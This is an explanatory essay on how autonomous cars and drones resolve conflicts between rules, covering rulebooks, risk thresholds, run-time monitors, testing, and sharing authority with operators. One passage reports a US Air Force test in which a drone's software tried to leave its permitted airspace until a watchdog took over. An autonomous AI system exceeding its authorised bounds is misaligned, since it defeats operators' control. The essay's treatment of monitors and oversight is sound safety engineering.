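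A rule in a rulebook is a formula that scores outcomes. An outcome that complies scores zero, and a worse violation scores higher. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above 45, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

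The rulebook also ranks the rules. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or their order can be left open. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

Censi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible paths:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
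|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank in between, with no order between the two. Path b is better than a because it does better on the highest rule and worse only on length. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise the same. But b and c are incomparable, because c does worse on lane keeping, b does worse on clearance, and they score the same on getting past the obstacle, the only higher rule.

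Censi and colleagues see such gaps in the ranking as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car's developers then fill in all the missing priorities before it drives. The car takes path c if they rank clearance above lane keeping, and path b if they rank lane keeping above clearance.

They also prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference between outcomes. A developer can set a priority between rules that had no set order, merge rules of equal rank into one suitable combined score, or add a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse earlier preferences. An operator who adds an important safety rule will usually want it near the top, so they should retest the whole ranking.

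### A ranking based on fault

One of the company's experiments shows how much can depend on a single priority. The planning software of a Renault Zoe research car received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

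When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

The ranking based on fault therefore chose the faster collision. A company's lawyers might prefer that ranking, but the people in the vehicles might not. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public discussion.

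Their experiments compare planned paths in a few prepared scenes. Changing the order of the rules changed the manoeuvre, but the experiments include no accident rates from public roads. The company's production software used about 15 rules in a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Ranking a dozen groups is much easier than ranking 200 rules, although the developers would still have to set priorities within each group.

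### Risk and acceptable limits

The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, but a vehicle has to choose before other people's actions are known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, such as the average, the worst case, or the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, and the rulebook counts only the risk above it.

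The threshold keeps the top rule from deciding every case, as it can in a strict order. Suppose one landing place has a 0.01% chance of someone walking underneath, and another has a 0.005% chance but would delay a patient's blood by ten minutes. A strict order with R2 at the top always selects the second place. With a threshold of 0.02%, both places are acceptable under R2, so a lower rule about delivery time can decide between them.

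Thresholds also allow the middle route home to be chosen. If the operator ranks noise first and accepts any score up to 6, the north and middle routes are equally acceptable on noise. The middle route then ranks higher under the second rule because it involves less time above the road.

The operator now has to choose a threshold for every rule, which for R2 means stating an acceptable chance of landing on someone. The vehicle also has to estimate these chances correctly. A drone that mistakes people having a picnic for a pile of coats will calculate a low risk and land.

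Finding the best manoeuvre under such a rulebook takes computation. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, also from 2026, Wongpiromsarn describes an algorithm that processes the rules from the top down:

1. It divides the range of possible control policies into boxes and calculates limits on the risk within each box.
2. It discards boxes that cannot contain a best choice for the current rule, and splits some of the others into smaller ones.
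3. When it has used its computing time for that rule, it passes the remaining policies to the next rule.

If any policy can meet a rule's threshold, the algorithm only has to discard the policies that don't. Otherwise, it looks for the policy whose risk exceeds the threshold by the least. When it stops, it returns a policy and, for each rule, a proven limit on how far that policy could be from the best available at that stage. The proof assumes a known limit on how quickly the risk can change as the policy changes. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge, with rules about collisions, hard braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

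Halder and colleagues developed a method that lets ordinary planning software follow a strict order of rules. They round each violation to one of a limited number of steps and combine the results into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. If each of three rules has ten steps, violations of 0, 3 and 9 become 039, and violations of 1, 0 and 0 become 100. The planner minimizes this number, so it chooses large violations of the lower rules over a small violation of the top one. The rounding loses some precision, because two violations that round to the same step count as equal. Halder and colleagues tested the method in numerical experiments.

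Besides ranking the rules, the designers of a rulebook make many choices about what to measure and how. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for evaluating a car's driving. The distance for passing a cyclist starts at 1.5 metres, increases with speed, and is then multiplied by a strictness factor of 1.25. Some rules measure how closely the car follows the recorded path of a human driver, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement. Anyone who compares two cars by their rulebook scores needs to know which rules produced the difference.

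### Changing the circumstances

Sometimes the vehicle can avoid breaking a rule by removing the cause of the conflict. Myers and Morley developed proactive plans for situated conflicts, such as a medical emergency that arises while every vehicle is busy.

A proactive plan combines the response the agent wants to make with steps that make it possible. A truck on a survey has two ways to become available: it can pause the survey or abandon it. The software adds one of these to the plan for responding to the emergency and considers the combination alongside the agent's other plans. It does so only under three conditions:

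- The current task is not nearly finished.
- The new task has at least as high a priority as the current one.
- At least one of the supervisor's rules recommends the combined plan.

The scoring method then chooses among all the candidates. A supervisor's preference for postponing tasks over abandoning them can therefore affect the choice.

An interrupted task may need clean-up steps. A truck that has already picked up supplies for another town should at least drop them at a local depot, where another vehicle can collect them. Myers and Morley wrote these steps by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five parts and the tasks did not affect each other. They warn that in the worst case, every combination of circumstances needs its own recovery procedure. The method reduces the number of conflicts, but it can leave engineers with more procedures to write.

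It also works only for circumstances the vehicle can change. A drone can't improve the weather or recharge in the air, but it could broadcast a warning above the festival asking people to clear a space. It could then obey both R1 and R2, if the warning started early enough and the crowd cooperated.

### Priorities that depend on context

A ranking of rules that suits an ordinary flight may be wrong in a disaster. Karafili, Lupu and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Analysis for Drone Systems*, therefore let the priorities between a drone's rules change with the context. They applied the method to military and disaster-rescue cases, in which several organisations have their own requirements for the same mission.

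Their method uses argumentation, a branch of logic that treats each rule as a reason for or against an action. If the link is lost, R3 supplies an argument for returning to base. If every route crosses a restricted zone, R4 supplies an argument against it. A further rule about priorities determines which argument prevails, and it can have conditions of its own:

```
normally                                      R4 over R3
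the authority has cleared the flight to enter R3 over R4
```

The winning chain of arguments can also serve as an explanation. After the flight, the operator can see that the drone entered the zone because it had lost its link and held a clearance.

Driving research uses similar priorities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, ranks groups of rules and allows the ranking to change. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules about road layout and drive a short distance against the flow of traffic.

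Somebody still has to supply the priorities. In *Argumentation-based Security for Social Good*, people set the context-dependent priorities by hand, and the paper suggests learning them as future work. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) notes that some argumentation methods need an order of preference from the start and others do not. When one is needed, the user either states it or derives it from general policies.

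The contexts in which priority rules apply can also overlap. If one priority rule applies to medical flights and another to flights near crowds, a medical flight near a crowd may have two contradictory rankings. The operator then needs another rule to decide which priority rule prevails, and has to check the priority rules for conflicts as well as the original rules.

### Ranking the drone's rules

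No ranking of R1 to R5 makes the festival drone fly to the field. R3 and R5 do not apply, and the other three rules compare the options as follows:

| Option | R1: land if the battery is low | R2: do not land above people | R4: do not enter a zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the spot | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Hover | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Fly out to the field | Broken | Kept | Broken |

Flying out breaks every rule that hovering breaks, and R4 as well, so hovering is better under any ranking of the rules and any set of positive weights. Wherever R4 ranks, the drone hovers if R2 ranks above R1 and lands in the crowd if R1 ranks above R2.

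The rules leave out the reason that hovering is a bad idea, which is that the drone will eventually fall. The operator can add it as a sixth rule:

- R6: do not run out of battery in the air.

If R6 comes second, directly after R2, the drone flies to the field. R2 eliminates landing in the crowd, R6 eliminates hovering, and only flying out remains. A complete order might be R2, R6, R4, R5, R3, R1. It gives these results for ordinary flights:

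| Situation | What the drone does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, people below, clear ground within reach by an open route | Flies to the clear ground and lands | R1 |
| Battery low, link lost, ground below clear, route home open | Returns to base if the charge will last, otherwise lands on the spot | R1 or R3 |
| Link lost, ground below clear, every way out crosses a zone | Stays inside the ring and lands | R3 |
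| Battery low, people below, every way out crosses a zone, field within reach | Crosses the zone and lands in the field | R1 and R4 |

The drone must compare whole courses of action to get these results. If its planner looks only ten seconds ahead, hovering does not break R6 within that time, so the drone will wait until it has too little charge to cross the zone. The ranking does not make it lawful to enter a closed zone, so the operator still needs an authorisation or a legal exception.

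R6 causes a separate problem when the drone cannot reach the field and must either land in the crowd or hover until it falls. If R2 ranks highest, the drone hovers, because R2 forbids landing on people but does not cover falling on them. In a rulebook, the operator can avoid this by replacing R2 with a measure of harm, such as the energy with which the drone hits people. Ignoring air resistance, a 2-kilogram drone that falls 50 metres hits with about 980 joules. If it descends at 1 metre per second, it hits with 1 joule, although its propellers can still cut someone. The drone would therefore land slowly in the crowd if it could not reach the field, and would fly to the field whenever it could, since that harms nobody. Because the measure includes harm from a fall, the drone would choose the field even without R6.

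Resolving one conflict can also expose another. Suppose the drone is on a medical flight with a low battery, people below and no link. Under the original rules, R5 doesn't matter here because R1 and R3 fix the landing place. Now R2 overrides R1. If the drone doesn't have enough charge to reach the base, R6 rules out returning as well. The drone then has to choose a landing place, but R5 requires it to ask first, and it can't ask without a link.

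Counting conflicts would not reveal this, because the situation was already on the list for other reasons. The operator has to work out what the drone would end up doing under each resolution. Under the ranking above, R6 takes precedence over R5, so the drone chooses a place by itself. Under the revised R5, it would go to the place approved before take-off, if that place is within reach.

### Conflicts that a ranking cannot settle

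A ranking decides between different rules, so it is no help when a single rule requires two things at once. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, use such cases to argue that autonomous systems need to resolve some conflicts by judgement while they operate. They classify conflicts by cause. The drone examples here are invented:

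| Type | Cause | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | Two rules directly contradict each other | One rule requires landing and another forbids it |
| Incommensurability | The rules appeal to values with no common measure | A faster delivery against the privacy of people in their gardens |
| Resource contention | Required actions compete for time, space or another limited resource | Two patients in different towns need the same drone |
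| Causal preclusion | Obeying one rule makes it impossible to obey another | Flying home uses the charge needed to reach the clinic |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The system doesn't know enough about the world | A shape under a tree may or may not be a person |
| Probabilistic uncertainty | Chance affects the outcome | A gust may push the drone into a zone |

Jones and colleagues accept that designers can resolve many contradictions between the rules themselves in advance, citing rulebooks as one method. They focus on conflicts that arise from the situation, because nobody can foresee every combination of rules and circumstances. They wrote simulations of an autonomous naval ship and ran two of the main scenarios 1,000 times each.

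In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port, not counting the fuel for the rescue. The researchers first had the ship weigh the value of a rescue against the value of returning, with various weights and safety margins. Some settings balanced rescues and successful returns well, but the ship sometimes saw the sailor and then turned away because its fuel was low.

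Most people would find that unacceptable, even if they accept that a search must end at some point. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a policy under which the ship may give up the search when fuel runs low, but never leaves a sailor it has seen. This policy performed nearly as well on both measures as the best-balanced weights.

In the other scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at the same time, and the naval ship can reach only one before the attacks end. Its standing duty to stop pirates applies equally to all four, so moving that duty up or down a list of priorities cannot determine which ship to help.

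The simulation compared choosing the nearest attack, the ship with the highest likely ransom, and the ship for which intervention would save the most on average. The last choice is based on both the ransom and the chance of arriving in time, so a 40% chance of saving $3 million ranks above a 10% chance of saving $8 million. This method avoided more ransom on average than either of the simpler ones.

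The researchers then added a memo from command saying that merchant ships of all sizes are now getting water cannons, which can drive off most pirates, and gave the cannons to two of the four ships. If the naval ship ignores the memo, it sometimes protects a ship that could have defended itself and leaves a more vulnerable one unprotected. To use the memo properly, it also has to judge how reliable its source is, since the same claim in a random social media post would deserve less trust.

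In another scenario, for which Jones and colleagues give no results, the ship faces a pirate attack and an unidentified drifting object at the same time. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, a technique meant for lifeboats, and deals with the pirates first. As with Myers and Morley's proactive plans, the best solution is to remove the conflict, but here the ship has to generate the extra step itself.

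### Judgement or a predictable order

These simulations support judgement during operation less strongly than they first appear to. Somebody could write the policy for the lost sailor before the voyage as a context-dependent priority, in which returning to port takes precedence during the search and rescue takes precedence once the ship has seen the sailor. A ranking of duties that are either kept or broken can't resolve the pirate attacks, but a rulebook could measure how much ransom each choice is likely to cost and select the ship accordingly.

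The water cannon example is a better argument for judgement, because whoever wrote the rules may not have known that water cannons mattered. But an operator who receives the memo can update the estimate of each ship's danger without changing the rules. The case for judgement is strongest when information arrives during the mission, nobody can send an update, and the existing measures cannot account for the information.

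Jones and colleagues set out the knowledge a system would need to do all this, such as the type of conflict it faces, the reliability of its information and new uses for its equipment. They do not claim to have built such a system, and they find no earlier method that provides all of this knowledge. They acknowledge that a system has to consider a great deal and still decide quickly, and that pirates could exploit its reasoning with feints. They relied on the scenarios being simple enough for it to be clear what the ship should do, and did not ask other people.

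A fixed order is useful because everyone can know it beforehand. An operator can run the festival case through a simulator, see the drone hover until it falls, and correct the ranking before any flight. Afterwards, an investigator can tell whether the drone followed its rules. If a system instead reasons afresh in each emergency, a good result in one test is weaker evidence of what it will do in the next, and the operator may learn which rule it sets aside only after someone has been hurt.

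When a conflict between rules could injure people, the operator should decide in advance which rule takes priority, wherever a check can find the conflict. Judgement is better suited to choosing between options that are equally acceptable under the safety rules, such as which of two empty fields to use. In some emergencies, every option will still break a safety rule in a way nobody foresaw. Putting a measure of harm at the top of the rulebook at least gives the vehicle a basis for choosing the least bad option.

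### Asking the people affected

Ranking rules also means deciding whose interests come first, and engineers have no special authority on that. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, examine a care robot that has to decide whether to give a person medication. Respecting the person's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm, and the right response depends on whether the medication is critical and how urgently the person needs it.

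They use a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing a situation to acting on it, and ask stakeholders for input on the choice. They then express the result as rules with defeaters, which are conditions that cancel a rule's usual effect. For instance, stakeholders might agree that the robot should accept a refusal of vitamins, but should call a nurse if the person refuses a drug needed within the hour:

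```
the person refuses medication      → do not give it
  unless it is critical and urgent → call a nurse
```

The robot has to recognise urgency correctly, and the people consulted may disagree. But they can discuss a written exception more easily than whether autonomy should have a weight of 4 or 5. A drone operator could use the same method for R5 by asking doctors how long a delivery can wait and residents near the clinic which landing places they would accept.

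## Enforcing, testing and changing the rules in operation

An operator who has ranked the rules still needs software that applies them while the vehicle is moving. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's route and manoeuvres, can take the rules into account itself. But planners are large programs that engineers revise often, and some include machine-learning components whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Many designs therefore add a run-time monitor, a smaller program that checks planned actions and intervenes if one would break a rule.

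### How a run-time monitor works

A monitor for R4, which keeps the drone out of restricted zones, could repeat these steps several times a second:

1. It reads the drone's position, speed and planned path, and the current map of zones.
2. It predicts where the drone will be over the next few seconds and tests whether any of that path lies inside a zone.
3. If so, it corrects the path or replaces it with a simpler command, such as braking to a hover.
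4. It records the time, the rule, the original command and the new one.

Prediction is necessary because the drone cannot stop at once. Suppose it flies towards a zone at 15 metres per second, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and may be 5 metres away from where its navigation system places it. If the monitor takes 12 milliseconds to react, it has to order braking about 43 metres before the boundary:

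```
distance needed to stop     15² / (2 × 3)  =  37.5 m
distance during the delay   15 × 0.012     =   0.2 m
possible position error                        5.0 m
total                                         42.7 m
```

The monitor's delay accounts for only 20 centimetres of this, so faster software would help much less than harder braking or more accurate navigation.

If the drone enters a zone anyway, the record helps an investigator find out why. The map may have been out of date, the monitor may have failed to predict the entry, or the drone may not have carried out the new command.

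### Correcting a car's planned path

The simplest monitors for cars apply the emergency brake when a collision is likely. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor, REDriver, that enforces a wider range of traffic rules with smaller corrections. They built it for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It sits between Apollo's planner and the controller that turns the planned path into steering and braking, so neither program has to change.

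REDriver calculates by how much the planned path keeps or breaks each rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the car plans to reach 85, the margin is 5. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation. Rules with several parts combine their margins:

```
margin(speed < 90)  =  90 − speed
margin(A and B)     =  the smaller of margin(A) and margin(B)
margin(A or B)      =  the larger of margin(A) and margin(B)
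margin(always A)    =  the smallest margin(A) along the planned path
```

The monitor then works as follows:

1. It combines the planned path with Apollo's predictions about other road users and traffic lights, and calculates the margin.
2. If the margin is above a chosen threshold, it leaves the path alone.
3. Otherwise, it finds the earliest moment at which the margin falls below the threshold.
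4. It calculates how strongly the margin at that moment depends on the car's speed, position and other quantities under its control, and changes the one with the greatest effect. If the change makes the margin worse, it halves the change until the margin improves.
5. It passes the corrected path to the controller, then checks the resulting commands for anything the path does not include, such as fog lights.

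In one example, a car approaches a junction just before the light turns red. Its planned path would take it 0.75 metres past the stop line after eight seconds. The formal version of the law applies within 2 metres of the line. After six seconds the car would be 8.15 metres away, which leaves a margin of 6.15 metres. With a threshold of 10, REDriver moves the planned position for that moment back by 7.7 metres.

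Sun and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation, in scenarios that they knew would make Apollo break Chinese traffic law. These tests used much lower thresholds than the example, between 0 and 1.2. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied with the law on traffic lights at three kinds of junction:

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
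| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0, the monitor intervenes only when the predicted path breaks the law, which is sometimes too late. With a threshold of 1.0, it also changes paths that were already good. At the T-junction, it changed 52% of Apollo's path updates at 1.0, compared with 8% at 0.7. An operator who makes a monitor as cautious as possible may therefore end up with more violations.

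The T-junction results stayed poor because traffic there was heavy and Apollo sometimes triggered an emergency stop, which overrides the planned path. That priority is sensible, but it prevented the monitor from enforcing the law in those runs.

The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and always less than 12 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 centimetres in 12 milliseconds, so the delay is acceptable.

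The claim that REDriver enforces traffic law needs more caution. In the tests, REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules and sub-rules. The others required features that the simulator did not support, such as fog lights. Sun and colleagues also counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs, which would be far too low a standard for R2.

### Stopping the vehicle or asking a person

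A monitor can also interrupt an action and leave the planner or a person to find another. In *AgentSpec*, each rule specifies an event (such as detecting a pedestrian), a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, carry out a prepared action, have a language model reconsider the plan, or ask the user to approve it. When a rule requires approval, the software enforces a permission requirement by blocking the action unless the user approves.

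The researchers connected *AgentSpec* to Apollo and ran eight scenarios in which the car had previously broken the law, caused a collision or got stuck. Six rules made every run comply. One of them makes the car leave more room when following, yielding and overtaking if the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. The rules and scenarios came from the FixDrive project, so this result has the same limitation as muDrive's tests on known failures.

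The rules written by a language model failed in three of the scenarios. In two, a single faulty rule did not give the right response to traffic lights. In the third, a rule limited the car's speed only in the fast lane, although the limit for fog or rain applied in every lane. A monitor cannot correct such mistakes, because it enforces the rules as written.

In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the arm carried out none of the dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, when the monitor was on. But its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took about 1 millisecond for the arm and 3 for an agent that writes code. The researchers give no corresponding figure for driving, and a rule that asks the user for input has to wait for a response. *ProbGuard* (2025) adds probabilistic prediction to the monitoring of such agents, so that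 software can act before a violation.

Monitors have also restrained real aircraft. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes a US Air Force test in which a drone's software tried to leave its permitted airspace. Each time the drone came close to the boundary, a watchdog program switched off its autonomous mode and sent it to a preset point. Aerospace America reports that a monitor called Guardrails limited the airspace, altitude and acceleration of an X-62 research jet, and that human pilots deliberately tried to exceed these limits but could not. In 2025, the developers of Guardrails began testing it with an AI pilot in simulation.

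### Several monitors on one drone

The monitors that protect a drone from different dangers may give incompatible commands. One may order a left turn to avoid a mast while another orders a right turn to stay out of a zone. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) resolves such conflicts with an arbiter above the monitors, called the Moral Compass. *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* (Skoog, 2017) describes it as the switch that determines which function controls the aircraft at any instant.

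Each monitor covers one kind of danger, such as hitting the ground, leaving approved airspace or having to make a forced landing. The ground-collision monitor grew out of systems for fighter aircraft and works in five steps:

1. It senses the aircraft's own state and the terrain or obstacles nearby.
2. It predicts several escape paths, allowing for wind and for errors in its estimates.
3. It calculates how close the aircraft would come to the danger and how much time remains to escape.
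4. If waiting any longer would be unsafe, it requests control, and the autopilot flies the escape.
5. It alerts the pilot and records what happened.

The designers also didn't want the monitor to interfere with the pilot. Waiting until an escape is necessary helps, for the same reason that a moderate threshold worked best for REDriver.

The arbiter chooses between monitors by comparing the consequences of ignoring each one. In a later set of slides, Skoog associates a collision in the air with loss of life, a collision with the ground with loss of property, and flying too close to another aircraft with bad behaviour. The drone may therefore have to crash to protect people, and NASA describes a case in which the system would sacrifice the drone to avoid an aircraft with a pilot on board. NASA's "rules of behavior" put safety above the mission and human life above the vehicle.

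This is a practical way of ranking rules, and it could handle the festival drone if it had the right monitors. One monitor would report danger to the crowd, another the approaching boundary and a third the falling charge. The arbiter would let the drone cross the zone because the danger to the crowd and the falling charge are worse.

Independent monitors are easier to test and replace than one large program, but they can keep taking control from each other. If the drone turns away from the mast, the zone monitor may take over and turn it back. NASA's first tests deliberately used unconnected monitors to study such interactions. In one flight with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, the arbiter had to pass control between route following, the zone monitor and the ground-collision monitor. The second version of the design added checks on how long a monitor stays active and whether the mission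 is progressing.

Flight tests began in May 2017, but Skoog gives no figures for delay or for how often the arbiter chose correctly. NASA reports that the team later could not complete its flight tests because of the pandemic and used simulators instead.

The work also contributed to an industry standard for run-time monitoring. The standards body ASTM (2021) revised it so that manufacturers can upgrade the complex, unassured part of the software after certification with fewer changes to the approval. They can use components whose source code they do not have, because safety depends on the monitor and the recovery functions. This reasoning covers a manufacturer who improves a drone's planner, but not an operator who edits a safety rule, because that edit changes what the monitor enforces.

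### Searching for violations

Testers can use written rules to look for failures before a vehicle carries passengers or flies over people. LawBreaker, the tool that supplied REDriver's rule language and test scenarios, does this by fuzzing, or running software on many automatically varied inputs. For a car, the inputs are traffic scenes with different vehicles, pedestrians, weather and signals.

The margins described earlier can guide the search. If the car stops 30 centimetres before the line in one scene and 3 metres before it in another, the first scene is closer to a violation. The tester varies that scene further, perhaps by making the road wet or having the light change slightly later, until the car crosses the line.

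Sun and colleagues list violations of 14 rules and sub-rules in the LawBreaker scenarios, including those on traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking, speed and signalling. Some violations came from too much caution. At two of the junctions, Apollo sometimes stopped at a green light although it had room to continue. Those runs would have passed a test that checked only for collisions.

PGFuzz applies a similar search to drone autopilots, using written policies about how the aircraft should behave. For the example drone, a tester could vary the wind, the battery charge, a crowd's position and the moment the link fails. The margin for R6, the rule against running out of battery in the air, could be the minutes of charge left on landing. The tester would then search for flights that land with less and less charge, and might find that R3 sends the drone home against a wind it cannot overcome.

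Newer tools connect testing more closely to rule writing. FixDrive (2025) turns a failed drive into a proposed rule. The scenarios in *ScenicRules* (2026) let a tester check whether a car that had to break a rule broke one of the less important ones.

### What a passed test shows

Passing every run is weaker evidence than it seems. If a car obeys a rule in all 20 runs of a scenario, as Apollo did with muDrive, its true failure rate in that same scenario could still be about 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

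| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that the result cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These figures also hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the flights or drives the operator cares about. Fuzzing deliberately violates the second condition. Apollo complied in only 18 of 100 runs at the single-direction junction because LawBreaker had selected that scene to make it fail, so the figure does not estimate how often Apollo would break the law on an ordinary day. Fuzzing can show that a failure is possible, but random testing is better for estimating how often it happens.

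Neither method covers situations that the tester leaves out. The US defence department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, warns that black-box software and AI components perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It recommends repeated testing throughout development, extensive simulation, and an assurance case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe.

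A test also depends on how somebody translated the rule. In Sun and colleagues' version of the red-light law, a car going straight on within 2 metres of the stop line must slow almost to a standstill within three seconds. They chose these numbers because the law gives none, so a car could pass the test with a manoeuvre that a police officer would consider illegal.

A vehicle can obey a bad rule perfectly, as when R1 makes a drone land in a lake. Testers therefore need to check both what happened to people and property and whether the vehicle followed each rule.

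### When the sensors are wrong

A vehicle can break a rule even when the rule is correctly written and enforced. If the drone's navigation system places it 3 metres outside a zone when it is really 5 metres inside, the monitor detects no violation of R4. REDriver has the same limitation because it depends on accurate sensor data.

A wider safety margin helps when the size of the error is known. An operator whose drone may be 8 metres out of position could extend every zone by 10 metres in the software. In one NASA ground-avoidance flight, a small drone flew at 45 knots with a buffer of 100 feet (about 30 metres). A margin this large can close a narrow route between two zones, so the operator has to weigh the added safety against the flights the margin prevents.

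Margins do not help much when the sensor misses something completely. If the camera fails to detect a person below, the software will not apply R2. A monitor that uses the same camera will repeat the mistake. A second kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, might detect the person. If each sensor missed one person in 100 and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in 10,000. But on a hot day the ground may be as warm as a person while glare affects the camera, so both sensors may miss the same person.

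The vehicle's own record will not show such an error either, because it contains the same wrong position or empty field. NASA's test ranges therefore track each aircraft with separate instruments, which NASA engineers expected to be accurate to within centimetres. Comparing the two sets of data shows whether the drone actually stayed outside the zone. An operator without a test range could make a similar check by filming the drone as it passes a surveyed marker on the ground.

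### Changing the rules during a mission

A rule that was right at take-off can become wrong during the flight. The simplest response is for the operator to edit the rule and send the new version to the vehicle, but some systems make such changes themselves. One is Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), an addition to the KAoS policy system that determines whether to change an agent's autonomy in the current circumstances (Bradshaw, Jung and Kulkarni, *Kaa*, 2005).

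Kaa uses a formal description of the agents, their actions and the context, together with an influence diagram. The diagram is a graph that links possible decisions to uncertain facts and to the value of each result, so software can calculate which decision is best on average. The researchers demonstrated Kaa in a project on clearing naval mines with robots and people working together.

A system of this kind could decide when to suspend R5, the rule about asking for a landing place. Suppose that asking is worth 90 points if the operator is free and 30 if the operator is busy, while letting the drone choose is worth 70 either way. Asking is better only if the chance that the operator is free exceeds two-thirds:

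```
90 × p + 30 × (1 − p) > 70
60 × p > 40
p > 2/3
```

The software would suspend R5 when the operator became busy and restore it later. This saves time, but it gives the drone more freedom just when nobody is watching it closely. The operator also may not know which rules were in force when something went wrong. One way to keep the benefit is to prepare two or three complete rule sets, check each one before the flight, and let the software choose only among those. Someone must also check what happens if the software switches sets halfway through a landing.

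Joint operations, such as the disaster-rescue missions that Karafili and colleagues studied, bring changes that one operator cannot prepare alone. Imagine that the medical drone is helping after a flood when the fire service brings in helicopters and asks all drones to stay below 60 metres. The operator adds a new rule:

- R7: stay below 60 metres.

R7 is sensible and looks unrelated to the other rules, but it can conflict with R3. If the link fails when the only open route home crosses a ridge 80 metres high, R3 requires the drone to return to base and R7 forbids it to climb over the ridge. R7 also blocks the short climb that might have restored the link.

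The operator therefore has to check the whole set again, as after any other edit, including a deletion. Removing an obligation or a prohibition cannot create a conflict, but it can leave a gap, and removing a permission may bring back a conflict that the permission had settled.

A change in flight raises some questions that do not come up on the ground. The drone may already be above 60 metres when R7 arrives, so the rule needs to allow time for a safe descent. A drone without a link will continue under the old rules, and others nearby should not assume that it has the new ones. A cautious procedure might be:

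1. Check the complete new set for gaps and conflicts.
2. Simulate it from the drone's present position, speed and battery charge.
3. Send the whole set with a version number, so that the drone never has half of each.
4. Have the drone switch at a safe moment and confirm the version it is using.

If the fire service needs the airspace immediately, the operator will not have time for all four steps. Sending an existing command, such as one to land at an approved place, is safer than writing a new rule in a hurry.

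The participants also need to agree who may change what. The fire service can ask for a lower altitude, but it should not be able to delete R2. Only the responsible aviation authority can relax a legal closure.

### Sharing authority between operator and vehicle

These methods still rely on people to foresee which changes may be needed. This is the main point of the objection that an agent under an operator's rules cannot adapt by itself. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais instead proposed letting authority over each part of the mission move between the operator and the vehicle.

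Mercier and colleagues base it on resources, the things either party needs to carry out a task. Control of the flight path, the camera and the battery's energy are resources, and so are permissions. If an authority withdraws clearance for a zone, a task that depends on it lacks a resource, just as it would if the camera failed. The software can deal with both problems the same way, by looking for another plan or another party who can do the task.

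It also checks the operator's orders. Suppose the operator tells the drone to fly to a second clinic, which needs 14 minutes of charge and clearance for a zone on the way. The drone has clearance but only 12 minutes of charge. The software can detect that the order will fail and tell the operator before the drone sets off. Under norm-based autonomy, the drone would do this only if somebody had written a rule like R6 and given it priority over direct orders.

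The 2008 proposal classifies conflicts by the parties involved, which are the operator, the agent, the world and the procedures that designers and regulators set. These invented drone examples show some of the combinations:

| Parties | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator and agent | The operator steers towards a clinic while the drone's software is flying it back to base |
| Operator and world | The operator orders a flight that needs more charge than the battery holds |
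| Operator and procedures | The operator orders the drone into a closed zone |
| Agent and world | The drone plans to land on a pad that another aircraft occupies |
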